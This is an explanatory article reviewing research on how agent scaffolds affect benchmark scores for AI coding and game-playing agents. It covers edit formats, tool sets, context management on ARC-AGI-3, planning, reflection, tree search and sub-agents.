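In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Can Bölük (2026) compared three edit tools inside one open-source scaffold. They used Codex's patch format, the search-and-replace format that Claude Code uses, and Bölük's own line-anchored format, hashline. When the model reads a file, hashline tags each line with its number and a short code computed from its content, such as `20:f1`. The model cites this tag to edit the line. If the line has since changed or moved, the code usually won't match and the tool will reject the edit, so the model is unlikely to overwrite the wrong line.

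To make the tasks, Bölük took files from React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, and inserted small bugs, such as a reversed condition or a missing early return. The model received a plain description of the bug and had to restore the file. There were 180 tasks, each run three times, and 16 models, although the title gives a different number.

The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3% when hashline replaced it, and MiniMax's more than doubled. 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% less output with hashline because it no longer produced retries. Bölük suggests that OpenAI's models handle the patch format because OpenAI has adapted them to it.

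Hashline's advantage over search-and-replace was much smaller. It matched or beat search-and-replace for most models. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, which Bölük puts at 5.0 points above Google's best method. Even if all 540 attempts were independent, chance could produce a gap of about that size. Many scaffolds already use search-and-replace, so their gain from hashline would probably be closer to Gemini's than to Grok's. The tasks also test only editing. On SWE-bench, a model must first find the bug and work out a repair, so the edit tool accounts for less of the result.

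A small retest did not reproduce hashline's advantage. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin tested both formats with three models on 20 tasks in each of three languages. The models solved 143 of 180 tasks with search-and-replace and 136 with hashline. The deficit came from Python, where they solved 50 of 60 tasks with search-and-replace and 41 with hashline. In TypeScript and Rust together, they solved two more tasks with hashline. Differences this small are weak evidence for either format. According to nwyin, Bölük's test gave models automatic feedback about errors in their code, which may have affected the formats differently.

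The best edit format seems to depend on the model. Bölük cites tests by the makers of Aider, a coding agent, in which changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the new format because it could not reliably write edits in it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Aider now has 13 formats and selects one to suit the model. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), OpenCode, another coding agent, gives GPT models a patch tool like Codex's and other models search-and-replace.

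### Fewer tools

Each extra tool adds a description to the prompt and another choice at every step. The best-known case for removing tools comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company. Zhang and colleagues report that cutting Vercel's tools from 15 to two raised success from 80% to 100%. These percentages mean little without the number of queries, which their table does not give. The improvement would be a single extra success if there were five queries, but strong evidence if there were 100.

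GitHub made a similar change to Copilot, reducing its 40 built-in tools to a core of 13 that cover reading and editing files, searching and using the terminal. It grouped the others under four headings that the model can open when it needs them. With the full set, the agent had ignored instructions, misused tools and called ones it did not need. After the change, success rose by two to five points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across public benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified. GitHub's post gives no margins of error, and a single run of 500 tasks could produce a gain of this size by chance, but it is plausible that the change helped.

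### One tool and a hundred lines of code

The team behind SWE-agent later took this idea further with mini-SWE-agent. According to *Nano SWE Agent*, the project's page on the Python package index PyPI, the core agent is about 100 lines of code and its only tool is the command line. It does not use the special format in which models normally request tools. Each command runs in a fresh process, so the scaffold does not have to keep a shell session alive. The history is a plain list to which every step adds its output. With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified.

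Its developers explain that models have become capable enough to do without much of SWE-agent's interface. A current model can do the work of the viewer, the search commands and the editor with ordinary shell programs. For the username bug, it might write:

```
sed -i '10s/\$/\\Z/; 20s/\$/\\Z/' validators.py && git diff
```

The first part corrects both lines, and `git diff` shows the result. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo needed a special editor partly because `sed` doesn't confirm its edits. A stronger model can check the edit itself by running `git diff` in the same step.

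In a controlled test, the effect of tools on the score depended on the model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four open-weight models in one scaffold, first with file, search and web tools alongside bash, and then with bash as the only way to work on files.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash only |
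|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron model lost more than half its score without the special tools. It kept calling tools that had been removed, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. The largest model scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified with bash alone, at less than half the cost, because it combined several operations in one command.

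With all tools, Mistral's model did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as the largest Nemotron, but with bash alone its score fell 23.2 points, and in 32.8% of those runs it never edited a file. Whether a model can do without the other tools seems to depend on its skill with the shell, which a high score in a well-equipped scaffold does not guarantee. On Terminal-Bench, the same model scored 6.7 points higher with bash alone, although with only 89 tasks that gain could be chance. Removing the tools also removed the automatic check after each edit, so these results reflect the whole interface rather than the number of tools.

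### What the commands return

A good error message identifies what the model needs to correct. When a search-and-replace edit fails in Claude Code, the model gets the message "String to replace not found in file", which doesn't identify the mistake. In nwyin's retest, about eight of 20 failed edits had line numbers in the quoted text, probably because the model had copied them from the display of the file. A message that pointed out the line numbers would have made the mistake easy to fix. About 11 other edits quoted code that did not exist, and for those it would be better for the scaffold to return the actual lines.

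Some scaffolds try to repair a bad quotation instead. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes up to nine attempts to match the text, with increasing tolerance for differences in spacing and indentation. A simpler version of this technique never repaired a quotation in nwyin's test, where models either quoted the code exactly or got it badly wrong.

A scaffold can interrupt a model that keeps repeating a failing command despite the error message. Fan and colleagues' scaffold inserts a reminder to try something else after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failures.

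Timeouts deal with commands that never finish. To try out the username form, a model might start Django's test server, which runs until someone stops it. Without a time limit on the command, the agent would wait until the whole task ran out of time, but with a limit, the scaffold would stop the server before the model could use it. One small agent on GitCode, a code-hosting site, therefore has a shell tool with a default limit of 60 seconds and a separate option to run servers in the background, with their output in a log file. Short limits can also stop commands that would have finished. In the SWE-bench Pro V2 comparison, mini-SWE-agent had a 30-second limit, so a model could not run a one-minute test suite as a single ordinary command.

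Limits on tool output keep one long result from burying the information the model needs. That problem may explain why GPT-4 Turbo scored lower when SWE-agent's viewer displayed whole files. Fan and colleagues cut each result to 24,000 characters, but a limit can also remove needed information. A long test run usually lists its failures at the end, so if a scaffold kept only the beginning, the model would see hundreds of passing tests and miss the one that failed. Keeping the beginning and the end, and stating how much was removed, avoids this. Shorter results also leave more of the context window for later steps.

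## How much depends on what the agent can remember?

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the scaffold has to fit everything the model needs from the job so far into that window. In coding, most of this is tool output. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that command results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn.

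If a scaffold only adds to the record, a long run eventually fills the context window and ends, even if the patch is unfinished. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent has this limitation. When Fan and colleagues turned off memory management in their scaffold, 78.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed a window of 32,000 tokens, but only 8.7% overflowed one of 128,000.

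### Options for a long run

Suppose an agent is fixing the Django username bug. It has read the validators file, corrected the first validator and run Django's whole test suite, which printed thousands of lines. Its context window is nearly full, and the second validator is still wrong.

The crudest remedy is to drop the oldest messages, which engineers call rolling truncation. It takes no extra computation, but the early messages include the search that located the fault, so the model may have to repeat that search.

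Masking replaces only old tool results, each with a short placeholder. If the model ran a test suite, its context still includes the command and the model's conclusions, but not the output. Another version removes less, keeping the beginning and end of each result.

Compaction would leave a summary, which would ideally record that both validators need `\Z` but only the first has it. Writing the summary takes an extra model call, and the agent loses any detail the summary omits.

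An agent can also keep notes in files, which survive when the scaffold clears the context window. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The model has to choose which information is likely to be useful later.

Many models write out private reasoning before each action. Some scaffolds discard that text after every call, so the model can see that it edited line 10 but not that it planned to edit line 20 next. Other scaffolds pass the reasoning back to the model. This makes the record longer, so it works best alongside compaction.

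Scaffolds also differ in when they compact the context. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Code compacted at a median of 168,000 tokens with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. In the sessions that *CTXAgent* (2026) describes, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 did not compact on its default settings, and the context grew to 277,000 tokens. With a larger window, the context reached 688,000 tokens, and the same answers cost 53% more.

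### Coding in a tight window

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6 on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with eight minutes for each, using two versions of one scaffold. One version showed the model the full record and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the newest four results whole, kept only the beginning and end of the rest, and cut them further as they aged. In one Django task, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

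This second version also had a stall detector, which prompted the model to change its approach when it repeated a failing command or kept rereading code without making an edit. It had a few rules for troublesome commands too, such as ones that print too much during setup.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with the full record | Solved with old results shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
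| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the model solved 34 tasks only with the second version and 5 only with the first, a difference far too large to be chance. The split in the middle window was 20 to 9, which is borderline. In the largest window, the second version no longer had an advantage.

Widening the context window from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens added 59 solutions for the version with the full record. Managing the record without widening the window added 29, about half as many. The comparison is rough because Lewis tested the window sizes at different times.

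The same package, without retuning, also helped three other models in the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solutions to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain in solutions could be due to chance.

On SWE-bench Pro, Lewis chose 316 tasks that required a lot of reading, which favours a scaffold that saves space. The number solved rose from 31 to 72 with a 49,152-token window, but with 262,144 tokens the two versions solved 101 and 99. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, the average share of target tests passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7% even in the large window, but each version fully solved only five of 183 tasks.

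Lewis did not test the parts of the package separately. Shortening the record probably accounted for most of the gain, because the stall detector also ran in the large window and produced no extra solutions there on the two SWE-bench tests. Much of the benefit came from letting the agent keep working. In the smallest window, the second version took twice as many turns and read more than twice as many tokens, because runs with the full record kept hitting the limit.

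Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with different software. They compared four ways of managing the record with leaving it unmanaged. Averaged over their four models, the gain from management on SWE-bench Verified was 35.7 points in a 32,000-token window, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8. In the smallest window, most unmanaged runs ended while the model was still looking for the fault. Managed runs went through much the same stages but lasted long enough to reach the repair.

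Individual results vary around these averages. Even at 128,000 tokens, the largest Nemotron model scored 59.8% without management and between 65.2% and 67.4% with it. Good management also doesn't fully replace a larger window, since none of the four methods raised that model's score above 58.4% at 32,000 tokens.

These windows are small by current standards. A frontier model with a window of several hundred thousand tokens will rarely fill it on a single bug fix, so the wide-window results are the better guide for that kind of work.

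### Masking or summarising?

Lindenbauer and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, tested whether summaries are worth using. They ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with three ways of handling the agent's history. The first kept everything. The second, masking, replaced every tool result older than the last ten turns with a placeholder. The third used summaries. Once 31 turns had accumulated, the scaffold condensed the oldest 21 and left the last ten intact.

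| Model | Everything kept | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

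In the first four rows, the score differences could be due to chance, and the practical benefit is that the cost per task usually fell by about half. Masking did as well as summarising, even though it needs no extra model call.

Shortening the record can lower scores. In the last row, Gemini with thinking on scored 4.0 points lower with masking and 9.0 points lower with summaries, and both losses are statistically significant. Its window held a million tokens, so a shorter record offered little benefit beyond lower cost and less clutter.

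Masking only slows the growth of the record, because the model's own messages still accumulate. Repeated summaries keep the record's length bounded. Lindenbauer and colleagues' hybrid of the two cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the cheapest method on average also combined the two approaches, removing old results first and summarising only if the record was still too long.

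Fan and colleagues also tried saving the removed results and giving the models a tool to reopen them. The models rarely used the tool, and in 36 of 64 test settings they never used it. Adding it made no difference to the average score compared with plain removal.

### Learning a game from scratch

Memory matters more when the agent has to learn something it cannot look up again. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games without instructions. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win. Unlike a coding agent, which can easily reread a file it has forgotten, an agent that forgets a rule of a game has to repeat the experiment, and every action counts against it.

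The score compares the agent's actions with a baseline from people playing for the first time. According to Towards AI, each level is scored as (human actions / agent's actions)², so an agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. A score of 100% requires finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Squaring makes the percentages easy to misread, since an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score only about 63%.

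ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models received the same information and that at least two people beat each game. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37%.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best official score, 7.8%, on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. It scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. OpenAI thought this was oddly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so it examined the runs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes in the official scaffold.

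The scaffold limited Sol's memory in two ways. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. It also used rolling truncation, which removed the oldest messages, including the early experiments, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had officially got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

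OpenAI published only the combined effect on the score, so the contribution of each setting is unknown. It observed that once Sol could see its earlier thoughts, it spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize soon found a similar effect.

### One model, two official scores

ARC Prize had kept its scaffold plain to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who build a system around it, The Decoder reported at the launch. Early tests supported this choice. In a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In July, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported.

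Unlike hand-made strategies, however, reasoning retention and compaction contain no knowledge of any game. ARC Prize now reports scores from two kinds of scaffold. The Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses the developer's own memory features, which compact long conversations and preserve the model's reasoning in a form outsiders cannot read. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the two "answer different evaluation questions".

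ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports both of the model's scores on the unpublished games and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |

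The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less at every setting. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little. In the Standard scaffold, Astra's score rose steadily with reasoning effort, probably because thinking harder before each move partly makes up for losing the thoughts behind earlier moves. More effort also reduced the cost in both scaffolds, because the model needed fewer actions.

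*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the advantage may come from the continuous, compacted record of the game.

Constantin also objects to a comparison that spread widely when Astra launched, in which Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. With both models in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Changing the scaffold adds another 35.9 points.

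The gap persists in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard scaffold and 100% in the Provider Adapter, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, presumably with the Provider Adapter. If so, which model is ahead depends on the scaffold, since Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in Standard and trails it by 2.3 in the Provider Adapter.

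The same list gives a single figure per model without naming the scaffold. A reader who compares Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% cannot tell how much of the difference comes from memory features.

### Custom scaffolds for the games

Other teams have built much more than a memory setting. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a scaffold in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against the record of past moves, and then uses it to plan. The agent's knowledge is thus stored as code that the model can correct and run.

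Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures include reruns, so neither isolates the scaffold's effect. Opus 4.8 played every game first, then the team reran any game below 80% with Fable 5 and kept the better score. With Sol, the reruns used the same model at a higher reasoning setting. Keeping the better score can only raise the total, but it is unlikely to explain most of Sol's rise, because Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

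NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%. The lower score matches ARC Prize's official result for Opus 5, which comes from unpublished games that other companies cannot run. The two scores therefore probably come from different sets of games, but a gap of 70 points is too large for the difference in games to be the main cause.

A custom scaffold does not guarantee a high score. Continual Harness, a scaffold listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays, but it scored 20.5% on the public games in June. Frieder's agent, which keeps its notes in files, reached 75.56% on a competition leaderboard using a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics processor. Frieder attributes that score to many complementary choices rather than any single component, so the notes explain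 at most part of it.

Several recent designs keep the full record outside the context window and let the model search it. According to Faisal, the model in the winning paper of ARC Prize's 2026 competition uses code to search a complete history of what it saw and did. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, reached 99.95% with a scaffold that logs every move in a file. Its developers cite research in which retrieving only the relevant parts of such a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar scaffold, at about the same score. Fan and colleagues' coding models, by contrast, hardly ever reopened old results. A coding agent can usually get the same information by rereading the file or rerunning the test, whereas in a game the log may be the only place to find it.

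## Do planning steps and search help?

A scaffold can also have the model plan before its first action, review a failed attempt, or search through several courses of action, or it can split the job among several agents. In experiments from 2024, search raised scores by about 2.5 to 9 points. In tests of newer models, planning steps helped some models and hurt others, elaborate search often did no better than simple search, and splitting up coding tasks usually lowered the score.

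### The plain loop

In the simplest structure, the model follows the loop from the username example and writes down its reasoning before each action. Researchers call this ReAct, for "reasoning and acting", after a 2022 paper. Codex works in much the same way, according to METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

A model in this loop can plan, check its work or change course, but the loop doesn't require it to. Each action also takes effect immediately, and many scaffolds provide no easy way to undo a bad one.

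### Plans and to-do lists

In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first receives the task without tools and writes a plan. It then receives the plan and the tools in a fresh prompt. For the username bug, a plan that began "find every validator that uses this pattern" would probably have led the model to the second validator.

A looser form of planning is a to-do list that the model writes and ticks off as it works. Claude Code and Codex both prompt the model to make one on long tasks. But the list can keep a model on a poor approach. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, identified its solution as weak only at step four, and submitted it anyway.

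*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested planning on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds: ReAct, planner-then-executor, and a design where a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions.

The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The fault involved fetching web pages and mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, so excluding the failed runs may have removed some difficult questions from their scores.

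The scaffolds also had different tools, which may explain part of ReAct's deficit. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds are easier to compare because they shared tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with the scaffold in which a rater reviewed the work. The gap isn't decisive with 86 questions, but these results don't suggest that the rater helped.

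Results differed for other models. GPT-5.5's scores on the harder questions varied by only 6 points across the three scaffolds. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, scored 22.6% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, 23 points lower than with its best scaffold. Starace had predicted that planning would help most on questions with attached documents, but it did not.

All five models ran with their reasoning mode off to save money. A model that reasons before it acts already does some planning, so a separate planner would probably add less in normal use.

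### Reflection between attempts

Reflexion, a method from 2023, adds a review after a failed attempt. The model receives the record of the attempt and a signal that it failed, then writes a short note on what went wrong. The scaffold puts the note in the prompt for the next attempt. After the incomplete username fix, the note might read, "I changed only the ASCII validator. Look for others." In independent repeated attempts, the model gets no information from earlier ones.

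Reflection needs a way to detect failure. A coding agent cannot see the benchmark's hidden tests, so it must rely on the repository's existing tests, tests it writes itself, or another model's judgement. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) lists published scores of 15.6% for GPT-4 with Reflexion and 20.2% for an agent with an automatic evaluator to judge success, both on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic copies of websites. This fits the idea that reflection depends on the quality of the judge, although the agents may have differed in other ways.

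### How tree search works

Tree search lets an agent try an action, look at the result and go back. Each state of the job, such as a version of the code, is a node in the tree, and each action is a branch to a new state. The most common form in this research, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

1. Select: start at the root and follow the most promising branches to a state with no branches of its own yet.
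2. Expand: have the model propose one or more next actions, carry them out and save the resulting states.
3. Evaluate: estimate how likely each new state is to lead to success, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Back up: pass the estimate up the path, and update the average value and visit count of every state along it.

When the budget runs out, the scaffold submits the best solution found.

The selection step has to balance branches that look good against branches that the search has barely tried. A standard rule picks the branch with the highest value of

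Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average value so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much the search favours neglected branches.

Suppose an agent working on the username bug can edit the first validator straight away (A) or search the file for similar patterns first (B). The tree search has visited each option once and estimates their values at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. With c = 0.5 and N = 2, A scores 0.6 + 0.5√(ln 2) ≈ 1.02 and B scores 0.92, so the tree search selects A.

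After A, the model runs the existing tests. They pass, but none covers the bug, so the new state gets a value of 0.5. Backing up changes A's average to (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 over two visits, and N is now 3. A's score falls to 0.55 + 0.5√(ln 3 / 2) ≈ 0.92, while B's rises to 0.5 + 0.5√(ln 3) ≈ 1.02. The search now tries B, even though B's average is lower. After B, the model finds and fixes both validators, and the new state gets 0.9, which raises B's average to 0.7. A greedy search, which always works on the option with the best value so far, would have stayed with A.

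### Early results from 2024

Koh and colleagues used a simpler version without the backing-up step. Their agent kept a list of states it could return to and always continued from the one with the highest estimated value. At each state, the scaffold sampled 20 replies from the model and tried the five most common actions. To estimate a state's value, the scaffold averaged 20 GPT-4o ratings of the run, based on screenshots, with 1 for success, 0.5 for on the way to success and 0 for failure.

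*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to bug fixing. Its value estimate came with a written explanation, which the model could read when it returned to an earlier state. In one run, the model stopped too early, after its edits passed its tests. The evaluator pointed out missing tests, so the model went back and wrote them. They failed, and the model then fixed the code correctly. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from 2023, had also combined tree search with written reflections, but on simpler tasks.

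| Benchmark | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Qwen2.5 72B | 18.0% | 24.7% |

VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena that requires looking at images, has 910 tasks, so its gains are well beyond what chance would explain. GPT-4o's gain on WebArena is only just beyond that level. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, chance could explain any single model's gain, but all five models that Antoniades and colleagues tested improved, by 4.0 to 6.7 points. They report an average improvement of 23%, but they divide each gain by the new score. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives about 30%.

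These are old models with low scores, and search was not the most effective change even then. AgentOccam, which does not use tree search, scored 43.1% in the same table of WebArena results. Koh and colleagues attribute this score to a better-designed input for the model.

### What search needs

An agent can explore only if it can return to an earlier state. This is easy in coding, where the scaffold can save each version of the files, but harder on a website, where the "back" button can lose text the agent has typed. Koh and colleagues reset the site and replayed every action up to the chosen state, which is slow. Some actions, such as placing an order, cannot be undone, so a search on a real website would have to avoid them.

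Search also needs a reliable estimate of each state's value. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search. Search raised this to 28.5% with one judgement per state, and to 37.0% with the average of 20 judgements. When the benchmark's own grading guided the search, the score was 43.5%. An agent doesn't have access to that grading in practice, but the result gives an idea of how much imperfect judgement lowers the score.

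METR's Triframe scaffold compares possible actions before taking one, so it doesn't need to undo any. Before each step, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. The drawback is that the raters have to predict an action's result, whereas tree search can observe it.

METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In preliminary measurements with later models, GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. A reasoning model can propose and reject several actions in its private reasoning before it requests one, which is much of what Triframe's actors and raters do. Outside search may therefore help current models less, but testing this would require running the same search with reasoning on and off.

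### Search in machine-learning research

Search suits agents that train machine-learning models, because every program they write produces a score. The main benchmark is *MLE-bench*, by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024). It has 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model, and measures how often an agent would have won a medal.

The best agent system when MLE-bench launched was o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of competitions. AIDE drafts a few programs, debugs those that crash, and then makes one change at a time to the program with the best score. *ML-Dev-Bench* (2025) reports that AIDE also beat the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands on MLE-bench with GPT-4o and o1. But AIDE was designed for Kaggle-style tasks, so its lead could come from its prompts and workflow as much as from its search.

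In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a team led by researchers at Meta (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separated the search policy, which chooses the program to work on next, from the operators, which are the prompts and procedures that draft, debug or improve it. They ran DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the competitions.

Replacing AIDE's greedy policy with Monte Carlo tree search or an evolutionary method, which combines and modifies a population of programs, gave no improvement with AIDE's original operators. Keeping the greedy policy and improving the operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding tree search to the improved operators raised it to about 47%, so most of the gain came from the operators. The new operators prompt the model to try simple solutions first, give it only the past results relevant to the current step, and prompt it to reason for longer.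 They also doubled the amount of text the model wrote, which may account for some of the improvement.

AIDE also keeps notes on past designs and their scores, but removing the notes made almost no difference.

The computing environment mattered more than either change. Running AIDE with o1-preview in the team's own environment raised the medal rate from the 35.2% OpenAI had reported to 45.9%.

The scores that guided the search also limited it. An agent can test its programs only on data it has, while the competition grades them on hidden data. Choosing the final program by its hidden score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points, several times the gain from tree search.

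*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions. Its scaffold runs an evolutionary search with eight agents in parallel. A separate process scores every program on the same data, with the answers hidden from the agents, which no longer grade their own programs. The team then removed one part of the scaffold at a time and measured the percentage of human competitors that the agent would have beaten.

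| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Single model calls in place of ReAct agents | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| No evolutionary search | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| No separate, consistent scoring | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Reliable scoring made the largest difference. Without evolutionary search, each agent started from scratch every time, and the result after 72 hours was 10.8 points lower, slightly more than chance would readily explain. The effect of replacing the ReAct agents could easily be due to chance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy scores confounded the earlier finding that advanced search gave no benefit with AIDE's operators. Their results support that view, since a search that keeps building on programs that scored well by luck has little advantage over a simpler one.

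Even so, more elaborate search is not always better. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all using GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. Scores measured how much each agent improved on an existing method, as a fraction of the metric's full range. A greedy agent that kept a change only if it raised the metric's score averaged 0.192. The best tree-search agent, which has four stages and a journal written by the model, averaged 0.193. An agent using Monte Carlo tree search came last.

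The greedy agent did well on tasks where small changes often helped and got stuck on tasks where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts out greedy and explores more widely once progress stalls. It outperformed all six of the others, but they designed it after seeing how those agents behaved, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

Papers on newer search scaffolds continue to report leads over AIDE. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that its scaffold, MLEvolver, won medals in 16 of 22 competitions. The relative gains it reports imply medals in 13 for AIDE and 14 for OpenEvolve, an evolutionary agent. These differences are too small to rank the three scaffolds.

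### Teams of sub-agents

A sub-agent is a separate model run, with its own context window, that a main agent starts to do part of a job. It receives a written brief and returns a report. The instructions in *Delegent* (2026), for example, call for reports of at most 150 words with file paths, line numbers and exact error messages. In Codex, the model controls when a sub-agent starts and what it receives. OpenCode has sub-agents with fixed roles, such as planning or exploring, and limits which tools each can use, as *Inside the Scaffold* describes.

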